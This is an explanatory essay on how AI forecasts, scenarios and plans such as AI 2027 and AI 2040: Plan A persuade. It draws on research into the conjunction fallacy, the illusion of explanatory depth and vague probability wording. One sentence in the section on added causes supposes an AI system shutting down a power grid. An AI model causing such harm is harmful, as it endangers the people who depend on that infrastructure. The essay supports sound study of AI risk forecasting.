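# Vagueness and detail in AI scenarios and plans: why they persuade and what spelling them out reveals

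## What are AI scenarios, roadmaps and plans, and what can they leave unsaid?

AI forecasts, scenarios, roadmaps and plans describe how artificial intelligence will or could develop and what people should do in response. Research groups, companies and governments write them, and officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories use them when deciding which rules to make and where to invest. Much of this writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can, or superintelligence, which means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No superintelligence has existed to compare these documents with, so readers judge them largely by how coherent they are.

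Two of these documents matter most here. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, is a dated story about how AI could become superhuman within a few years. In one ending developers race on, and in the other they slow down. It appeared in April 2025 as a forecast, with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026 and is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

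### What each kind of document claims

A **forecast** is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date, so that someone can score it later. Public arguments about AI are seldom that specific, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It is the working paper of a project, LEAP, that asks 339 experts for such numbers every month. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of them by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

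The Brier score, a common penalty for such forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who gave a 20% chance of the event happening by 2030 scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if it has happened by then, and 0.04 if it hasn't. One result can't show that 20% was wrong, since events with a one-in-five chance do sometimes happen, but over many questions bad forecasters get worse scores than good ones.

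The forecast then depends on what counts as the event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland says he put only 2% on 2027 because he took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had accepted a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, in a form that computers have checked step by step. On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will still resolve "no". The forecasting platform Metaculus (2024) asked a narrower question, about an AI "operating independently"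 whose proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that a mathematician found together with an AI may not count.

A **scenario** is a step-by-step story of one possible course of events, with or without a probability. Many authors leave the probability out on purpose. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, contrasts forecasts, which give the outcomes people consider most likely, with scenarios, which are "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five futures. They range from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and poses severe risks. The office wants officials to test policies against each future and declines to estimate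 how likely any of them is. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) feeds three sets of assumptions into an economic model, also without assigning probabilities. It finds that GDP in 2030 would be 1.6% higher than without AI under the modest set and 32% higher under the extreme one.

Critics can't refute a scenario of this sort by pointing out that it didn't happen, but they can show that its parts contradict each other or that the whole set of scenarios misses the future that mattered. *AI 2027* uses a scenario to make a forecast, and the two forms fit together awkwardly because a story needs one date for each event, while a forecaster usually spreads probability over many. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians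 (the dates by which they gave it an even chance) were somewhat later.

A **roadmap** is a high-level sequence of stages towards a goal, usually without the mechanism that leads from one to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, sets out three stages in this form, though it uses them to sort forecasts and not as a route to follow. First an AI system with some capability exists, then firms build it into widely used products, then society measurably changes. The order is plausible, but it is unclear how long each gap lasts and what closes it, and the precedents in the report vary too widely to give much guidance. American manufacturers waited two to four decades between adopting electricity and seeing productivity rise across the sector, while ChatGPT went from launch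 to 100 million users within two months. A roadmap fails if the stages happen in a different order, or if nothing causes one stage to lead to the next.

A **plan** proposes what someone should do and claims that doing it will bring about a stated result. People may be unable to carry it out, or they may carry it out and not get the result. The AI Futures Project makes this distinction in Plan A. It recommends that governments adopt the plan and doesn't expect them to, but it predicts what would follow if they did. Those predictions wouldn't be wrong if Washington and Beijing never signed a deal, but if they signed one as described and it collapsed within a year, that would be strong evidence against the predictions.

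### The gaps in a two-sentence plan

Here is an invented plan for avoiding a dangerous race:

> The leading AI powers agree to pause before anyone builds superintelligence, and inspectors check that everyone complies. Researchers use the pause to make AI safe.

It reads well enough but lacks *operational detail*: who does what, when, by what means, with what resources, and what happens if it fails. The table marks where these details are missing.

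| Words in the plan | Who acts? | By what means? | What if it fails? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "agree to pause" | Which governments, and who opens the talks? | A treaty, parallel national laws, an informal promise? | Do the others pause if one refuses? |
| "before anyone builds superintelligence" | Who decides that the moment is near? | Which test of an AI system's abilities? | What if the warning comes too late? |
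| "inspectors check" | Who employs them and lets them in? | Do they examine chips, power use, computer code? | What follows if they find a secret project? |
| "make AI safe" | Whose researchers? | Which methods, on whose computers? | Does the pause go on without a solution? |

Some of these blanks are harmless. For example, governments could decide quite late who pays the inspectors. Others hide a *missing step*, a cause or action that the story needs but does not state. Inspectors can check compliance only if they can tell a data centre that has paused from one that is cheating, so somebody has to develop and install the equipment first, and neither sentence mentions it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes finding this gap in the group's own scenario. The group wanted the US and China to pause before either built a superhuman coder, but realised that much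 of the verification technology did not exist yet, so it added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

A *necessary assumption* is one without which the conclusion of a scenario or plan no longer follows. The invented plan has at least one, that the pause will last as long as the safety research needs. If the agreement holds for three years and the research takes ten, the plan fails even though the powers agreed, the inspectors did their job and the researchers used the time. Authors can state a necessary assumption and defend it, or change the plan so that it no longer depends on it. Plan A avoids this one by allowing its pause to continue indefinitely if the safety problem stays unsolved.

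### What "and" and "or" do to probabilities

Filling in the blanks affects how likely the whole thing is, and two rules of probability say in which direction.

A *conjunction* is two or more things all being true. It is never more probable than any one of them, because every future in which all of them happen is also a future in which each one happens. For two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

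Suppose the powers have a 50% chance of agreeing to pause, inspection has a 60% chance of working if they agree, and the researchers have a 50% chance of succeeding in time if both of those happen. The plan then has a 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15% chance of working, even though no single step looks hopeless.

The word "given" matters in that formula because one step's success can change the chance of the next, so anyone who multiplies the probabilities has to ask how the steps affect one another. Five independent steps with an 80% chance each will all succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If each success makes the next step 95% likely, the figure is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65%.

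A *disjunction* is at least one of several things being true, and it is never less probable than any one of them:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If a treaty has a 30% chance, parallel national laws have a 20% chance, and there is a 10% chance of getting both, then the chance of getting at least one is 30 + 20 − 10 = 40%.

Whether a new detail lowers or raises the probability therefore depends on whether it adds an "and" or an "or". If the author of the invented plan specifies that the powers sign in 2029 and that an American president proposes the deal, fewer futures match the story and its probability can only fall or stay the same. A fallback works the other way. Suppose a second method of checking would succeed in half the cases where inspection fails. Verification then works with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the plan as a whole rises from 15% to 20%. (This is a better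 plan and not merely a fuller description of the old one.)

### The puzzle

Vagueness can hide an implausible step. The AI Futures Project discusses the common goal of beating China to AGI and quotes the writer Gwern's question, "Then what?" If the US got there a year ahead, it could hack Chinese projects to sabotage them, lobby for air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy the growth until China catches up. Each option has different odds and downsides, which someone who hears only "win the race" never has to consider.

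Adding detail, the obvious remedy for vagueness, can also make an improbable story feel probable. A story that adds particulars to an outline cannot be more probable than the outline (the conjunction rule), yet in experiments people often judge it to be. The same post warns that authors are susceptible to this too. After writing out one future at length, they find it easier to imagine than the futures they never wrote, so they may overestimate its probability. They may also grow more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over.

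A reader may find an outline convincing because they haven't noticed a step that nobody could carry out. Asking for more detail helps expose such steps, but it can also make a scenario more vivid, and readers may find it convincing for that reason.

Containing something unlikely is not enough reason to reject a scenario. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even more unlikely. That seems right, since any decade is likely to bring some surprises. The exact story will almost certainly not happen, but that is a weak objection unless the conclusion depends on the unlikely parts.

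### Three faults that are easy to confuse

A critic who calls an AI plan "unrealistic" or "hand-wavy" may mean that its wording is vague, that it is missing a mechanism, or that it relies on an explicit assumption that probably won't hold. Each of these faults needs a different fix.

A claim is vague when two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether it came true. "AGI" is the standard example. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Writers have used "AGI" for both, though the dates are 69 years apart. Defining the term and setting a rule for settling disputes fixes this. Without that, Mayland warns, "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

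A claim can be clearly worded and still omit the mechanism. For example, someone might claim that by 2030 inspectors will detect any AI training run above a stated size within a week. Anyone could check in 2030 whether this came true, but the claim leaves out what device would detect the runs and who would install it. Defining the terms more precisely wouldn't supply those details. This omission hurts plans more than forecasts, because a forecaster can sometimes extrapolate a trend without knowing what drives it, while the people carrying out a plan need to know which specific actions to take.

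A plan can rest on an unlikely assumption without hiding it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that Plan A gives a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, happens. Describing the treaty in more detail would not by itself raise that chance. An assumption this unlikely would undermine a forecast's conclusion, but it need not undermine a recommendation, because Plan A is asking governments to make the assumption true. A critic has to argue that governments couldn't do so or that the promised results wouldn't follow. Kokotajlo partly concedes the second point, putting the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. Combining the two figures gives about a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and escapes catastrophe under it. The overall chance of escaping catastrophe is at least that high, since it also includes every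 other route.

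## Why can an outline feel convincing when its mechanism is missing?

Someone who accepts the two-sentence pause plan has usually not noticed that it leaves out the inspection equipment. They read "inspectors check that everyone complies", feel they know roughly how that works, and read on. Psychologists have studied this feeling for more than two decades, mostly in people's understanding of zips, toilets and tax policy.

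### Knowing what a thing does and knowing how it works

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one understands how something works, which lasts until one tries to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named it in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge.
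2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, with a causal chain connecting the steps.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports "a strong drop" each time participants re-rated their own understanding, and says that their ignorance often shocked them. Warning people about the coming test made the drop smaller but did not remove it, according to Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015). In later experiments on government policies, average ratings fell by about 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale.

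People overrate some kinds of knowledge more than others. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, the illusion was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and much smaller for facts and narratives, such as capital cities and film plots. An AI scenario has the form of a film plot, so readers can probably judge quite well whether they could retell *AI 2027*. They are worse at judging whether they know how each event would cause the next, and they may mistake being able to retell the story for knowing this.

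Keil attributes the illusion partly to a confusion between levels. A person who learns that brakes slow a car feels a rush of insight and assumes they also understand the brake lines and pads. An outline describes only what each part does. Readers of "Inspectors check compliance" understand the role of inspection in the plan, and they may assume they also understand how it would work.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested whether people were answering an easier question than the one intended. They had 83 students rate and then explain a zip and a manual air pump. Some students first rated their general understanding, as in the original study, and others rated how well they understood the physical workings. With the more specific question, the illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zip. Much of the original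 effect may therefore arise because people first rate their understanding of what a device does and then, after explaining it, their understanding of how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives an everyday example of the ambiguity. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

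On this reading, people judge their own understanding better than Rozenblit and Keil thought, but an outline can mislead them just as easily. Nobody tells the reader of a roadmap to think about mechanisms, so most readers will answer the easier question. The same reading suggests an easy precaution, which is to ask "do I know what would cause this?" before deciding whether a plan makes sense.

In the same experiment, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked some students to compare each device with similar ones before explaining it, expecting deeper explanations. The explanations stayed shallow and the illusion grew, mainly for the zip. This was a small study of two devices. Still, analogies are common in writing about AI, and comparing a future inspectorate to nuclear inspections could make readers feel they understand it better without telling them how to inspect a data centre.

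### Borrowed understanding

People also mistake other people's knowledge for their own. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman and a colleague told participants about made-up phenomena. Participants said they understood a phenomenon better when told that scientists had explained it. "They think knowledge in other people's heads is in their heads," Sloman said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study reveals people's inflated senses of their own knowledge* (2017).

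Readers can easily make this mistake with an AI roadmap from a well-known laboratory. They know that experts wrote it, so they may assume that somebody has worked out the steps, and it is hard to distinguish feeling that the steps exist from knowing what they are. The experts may be making the same assumption about each other. Ylikoski argues that scientists must constantly judge work outside their own speciality, and that they rely on indirect signs such as reputation to do it. An AI researcher who writes "governments verify compliance" may be relying on arms-control specialists, who may be relying on engineers to invent the sensors.

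A short lesson can make people more likely to overestimate what they know. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* describes experiments in which researchers gave online participants one short lesson on a topic such as GPS. Those who had the GPS lesson were more likely than a control group to claim knowledge of GPS terms that the researchers had invented. The researchers think that people who learn the basics start to see themselves as experts. Someone who has just read a clear summary of AI progress may overestimate their knowledge in a similar way.

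### What a falling rating can and can't show

If people lose confidence in a plan when they try to explain it, that doesn't by itself show that the plan is missing something. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people rated their knowledge of six items, explained one, and then rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the items they hadn't explained. After trying to explain a zip, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms. The attempt seems to have made them doubt their knowledge in general.

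Part of the fall in ratings has nothing to do with explaining. People often give higher ratings the first time they answer a question than the second, so Meyers and colleagues added control groups who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Wilson notes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that these groups' ratings also fell, though by less. Wilson also raises regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when people repeat a test. This pushes low ratings up as well as high ones down, so it shouldn't lower the average alone unless researchers pick out the items that people rated highest. In Wilson's own experiments, ratings fell even more for devices that people had not explained than for those they had, and some of the effect lasted a week.

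So the drop is a real fact about readers, but a complete and workable plan might produce it too, because few people could explain a complete treaty from memory. The exercise is useful when the person writing the explanation gets stuck at a particular point, such as how inspectors would recognise a hidden data centre, and can then check whether the plan covers it.

### Do people change their minds when they notice the gap?

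*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with political policies instead of devices. In the study, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax, sanctions on Iran and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then explained how two of the policies work and rated their understanding of those two again. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

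The more striking claim was about opinions. The researchers measured how extreme an opinion was by its distance from the middle of a seven-point scale:

extremity = |position − 4|

Someone strongly in favour (7) and someone strongly against (1) both score 3 for extremity, and a neutral person scores 0. Among participants who gave their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. The change was small even in the original study, and there was hardly any for two policies, merit pay for teachers and a higher retirement age.

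In a second experiment, explaining how a policy works again moderated people's opinions, but listing reasons for their position did not. In a third, participants could give a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest initial views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues concluded that explaining a mechanism forces people to confront their ignorance, while reasons can rest on values, hearsay and general principles.

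The result was attractive because it suggested a simple way to calm political arguments, but the finding about opinions has not held up. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment with 306 and then 405 people, where the original had analysed 112, and the third with 343, where the original had analysed 92. They registered their methods in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate. None of the key effects was statistically significant.

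*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) found that citizens who had spelled out their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions, the opposite of the original result. FORRT's atlas of replications lists both attempts as failures in its entry on *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. Attempts to get other benefits from the exercise have not gone well either. In a preregistered experiment with 296 people, *I Know That I Know Nothing* (Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo) found no evidence that it weakened people's prejudice against groups whose worldview they think differs from their own. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (Humiston and Rand, 2023) even reports that it can make persuasion harder.

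Replications still find that people feel they understand a policy less after trying to explain it, but they give no reason to expect that people will also support it less. Keeping that support can be rational. Someone can favour a flat tax because it seems fair without knowing how the tax office would run it. Similarly, a supporter of an AI pause might fail to explain how inspection works, admit it, and still support the pause because the risk seems too great to accept.

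The wording of a challenge also affects how people respond. Crawford and Ruscio did replicate an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. Asking people why they support a plan may therefore strengthen their support, while asking how a step would happen at least makes them less sure that they understand it.

### "Serious possibility"

An outline can also leave out how likely its author thinks the event is. Sherman Kent, who worked on the CIA's National Intelligence Estimates, describes a classic case in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951, one of these estimates concluded that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase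 to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the text, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. These specialists had gone over the estimate together, but because of the phrase they hadn't noticed that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely. Kent wondered whether they had spent five months agreeing on estimates "with no real agreement at all".

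With a colleague, he drew up a table of five phrases:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban "serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and similar phrases. Many colleagues resisted. Kent called them "poets", and one of them replied that he was giving language a "bogus precision". Their better argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent admitted this and deplored it.

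Later measurements partly support both sides. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by Kent's colleague Wark, found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked people what probabilities they took sentences from the IPCC's climate reports to convey. The reports use a fixed scale that assigns each phrase a range of probabilities. Even with the scale in front of them, many readers gave numbers outside the intended range, usually closer to 50%. Their answers matched the scale better when the numbers were printed next to the words.

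Loose wording also protects forecasters from being proved wrong. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner point out that a forecast that something "could" or "may" happen also allows that it won't. They cite a 2010 open letter in which economists and investors warned that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases risked "currency debasement and inflation". Inflation stayed low for years. The historian Niall Ferguson, one of the signers, replied that they had warned of a risk and had given no date.

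The vague sentence that all the board members approved hid how much their estimates differed, and it can't be given a Brier score. Numerical estimates can. No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951, so a board member who had written down 20% would have scored 0.2² = 0.04. Kent's 65% would have scored about 0.42, and a colleague's 80% would have scored 0.64, sixteen times the penalty for 20%.

Readers of "AGI could arrive within a few years" have to supply both the meaning of "AGI" and the odds. Two readers who differ on both can agree with the sentence now and both believe later that it was right. A stated probability would let them see that they disagree, though people can make up numbers as easily as they can choose vague words, so it wouldn't make the forecast right.

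### One text, several plans

Kent's board members each read their own odds into a phrase, and readers can do the same with an unstated action. In the two-sentence pause plan, "inspectors check" might mean an international agency to a diplomat, American spy satellites to a defence official, and sensors built into chips to an engineer. Each may object to the others' version: the defence official doesn't want foreign inspectors in American data centres, and the engineer doubts that satellites can tell what a chip is computing. All three can sign the outline, because each is endorsing the plan in their own head. (An author can also switch between these versions as objections come in.)

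People often fill such gaps optimistically. In survey experiments for *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling presented voters with candidates who took either precise or vague positions. Vagueness did not put voters off and sometimes attracted them, especially when the candidates had party labels. Voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them, but they were not correspondingly pessimistic about vague candidates from the other party.

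If readers of AI plans behave similarly, people who already trust a plan's authors will read a vague plan most generously. A voter chooses between people and may reasonably leave the details to the winner. But anyone carrying out a plan that depends on inspectors eventually has to choose one kind of inspector, and some of the plan's supporters will then find that they had agreed to something else.

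A vague agreement isn't always a mistake, since negotiators may sign one expecting to settle the details more easily once they are committed to talks. The signatures then show that the parties want some agreement, but are weak evidence that they would accept a particular version.

### When concrete wording is more convincing

There is good evidence that vagueness isn't persuasive in general. In *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit* (2010), Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke gave people statements with the same content but either concrete or abstract wording. People judged the concrete versions more likely to be true.

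The clearest comparison of outlines and details comes from a consumer research paper, *Explanation Fiends and Foes* (2013), in which Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues described new products with more or less detail about how they worked. Some people, the "fiends", wanted the mechanism and were dissatisfied with a surface account. The "foes" felt that they understood less after a detailed explanation than after a coarse one, and so liked the product less. The same added detail can therefore persuade some readers and put off others.

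These findings are compatible with the illusion of explanatory depth because the two concern different things. Concrete wording makes a claim easier to picture, while leaving out the mechanism keeps readers from discovering that they can't follow it. An outline can do both by vividly describing inspectors walking through a data centre but leaving out what they measure. Added details can even make a story seem more likely when they make it less likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The evidence supports the claim that an omission is easy to miss when the surrounding words are familiar, when experts seem to have dealt with it, or when readers can fill it in to suit themselves. It doesn't support the broader claim that vague plans persuade.

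### From zips and tax policy to AI forecasts

None of these experiments used an AI forecast or plan, so applying them to AI means extrapolating. A participant can compare their own account of how a zip works with an expert's, but nobody can give an expert account of how the first superintelligence worked.

Keil suggests that one reason people overestimate how well they understand things is that they rarely know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't easily test themselves. Ylikoski argues that scientists are worse off than the participants in Keil's experiments because they have no correct expert answer to check their own against. He adds that scientific journals have many rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which often remain implicit or vague. Writers of AI scenarios have even less guidance and have to wait years for the events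 that could correct them, so they probably find it harder to notice what they don't understand.

Mental illness may be a closer parallel than zips, since even specialists have a limited understanding of it. Zeveney and Marsh (2016) studied the illusion for mental illness in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, and Wilson lists their work among the studies in which people overestimated their causal understanding. The illusion can therefore occur even where society as a whole knows little. Researchers have found it in both experts and novices, so officials and AI researchers may have it too.

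The policy experiments are the closest match to AI plans, but they measured how much people supported a policy, not how probable they thought an outcome was. Someone may reasonably support a flat tax without understanding it. But "this treaty will hold until 2040" is a factual prediction, and people who find they can't explain what would keep the treaty in force might well become less confident in that prediction. The failed replications don't show whether this happens, because participants didn't have to estimate probabilities.

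A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could prepare two versions of a published AI plan, one complete and one missing an essential step. Readers would estimate the probability that the plan would work, explain how it would work, and then estimate the probability again. A control group would give both estimates without explaining anything. If explaining helps people find gaps, confidence should fall more for the incomplete version. If it only makes people humbler, as the zip-and-snow result suggests, confidence should fall about equally for both.

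Even a clear result would not settle how much mechanism is enough. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because events have many causes and nobody could list every condition. By a strict enough standard, everyone has an illusion of understanding about everything, so pointing out the illusion no longer helps distinguish good plans from bad ones. Heck recommends treating explanations as provisional and testing them in ways they could fail, for instance by registering predictions before seeing the data. For an AI plan, that would mean naming the steps the result depends on and saying in advance what would show that one of them had failed.

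## Why can added detail make a story seem more likely?

Naming the steps of a plan makes it easier to test, but can also make it sound more likely, contrary to the conjunction rule. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this pattern even among professional forecasters. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

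One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Nobody saw both versions. The participants chose from nine categories, running from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The averages were 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few high guesses from dominating.)

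The forecasters also judged a pair of statements about oil, and 245 students judged a pair about a flood:

| Short version | Longer version | Longer ÷ short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations: 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% | 1.6 |
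| A flood somewhere in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% | 1.4 |

Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students that the police were again investigating Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and asked them to rank several possible findings by probability. For half the students, one possibility was that he had killed an employee. The other half read that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, which cannot be more likely because it excludes killings for any other reason. Yet 50% of those who saw the motive ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who did not.

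### How a cause lends its effect credibility

The best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy involves Linda, a fictional woman of 31 who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, but 85% chose it. They attribute this to *representativeness*, meaning that people judge how well a description fits what they know of Linda, and feminism improves the fit. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided this error.

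The forecasts of a break in diplomatic relations don't describe a person whose personality a detail could fit, so they need another explanation. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people respond to the link between a cause and its effect, and they tested this with a health survey. In one version, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from the survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was a different, unrelated participant, the error rate fell to 29%. Both versions added the same fact, but age helped to explain the heart attack only in the first.

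People find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are together. Suppose that the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland is 1%, that an invasion would lead to a diplomatic break 40% of the time, and that all other routes to a break add 0.2%. Then

P(invasion and break) = 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4%

P(break) = 0.4% + 0.2% = 0.6%.

Readers of the longer version think first of the 40%. They know that an invasion is unlikely, so they adjust downwards, but if they stop at 2%, their estimate is still far too high. Tversky and Kahneman think that people adjust in this way rather than simply answering the wrong question. As evidence, they cite students who had committed the fallacy when estimating percentages in the health survey. On average, these students said that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group, asked what share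 of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, said 59%.

Adding a cause or motive most reliably raises people's estimate of an event's likelihood when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely and would not have come to mind unprompted. This may be why the oil pair shows a smaller effect than the Polish one, since anyone who pictures oil consumption collapsing probably already thinks of high prices. AI scenarios can include many such causes. "The US and China agree to pause AI development" may sound far-fetched. It sounds more plausible with "after an AI system shuts down a power grid" added, even though the longer version describes fewer possible futures.

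People may also average the probabilities of a story's parts when they should multiply them. Irvine (2024) studied how people judge a case that consists of several elements and found that most averaged the strength of the evidence for each, while fewer than 10% multiplied. If one claim has an 80% chance of being true and an independent one has a 20% chance, the chance that both are true is 16%, but the average is 50%. To someone who averages, the two claims together therefore seem more likely than the weak one alone. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because an average can't exceed both of its parts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a runner's chances, 48% ranked a fast second half-mile together with a mile in under four minutes as more likely than either result alone.

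Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they point to a bias in favour of plans. A successful plan is a sequence of likely steps, while a careful plan can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. If a plan has seven independent steps with a 90% chance each, it succeeds 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Failure is slightly more likely, but it can seem less likely because a story of success consists of seven likely events, while a story of failure has to include one with a 10% chance.

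### Did people misread the question?

Some psychologists doubt that these answers are errors. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people sensibly assume the description of Linda is there for a reason. The description would be irrelevant if "probable" had its mathematical meaning, so people take the word to mean something like "plausible" or "conceivable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 Munich students to answer the Linda problem and then explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the group's 39 paraphrases were mathematical. When 20 other students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, none broke the rule.

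People can favour the more detailed option even when they are choosing a bet rather than judging what is likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones and let students choose a sequence of colours, which would win them $25 if it turned up within 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter sequence also turned up. Among 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because its mix of colours looked more typical of a mostly green die.

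*Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used bets, in a study of the 2024 US presidential election. People valued bets on an election result combined with an economic outcome more than bets on a single event. The pattern was stronger when the combination suited their party, for example a Harris victory and a better economy if they were Democrats. But people may like holding a bet on the future they hope for. Miao and colleagues favour explanations based on preferences, so their result is weaker evidence that people misjudge probabilities.

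The objection about wording is also weaker against the Istanbul experiment than against the Linda problem, because the forecasters chose between percentages, and "0.5%" is hard to read as a measure of how good a story is.

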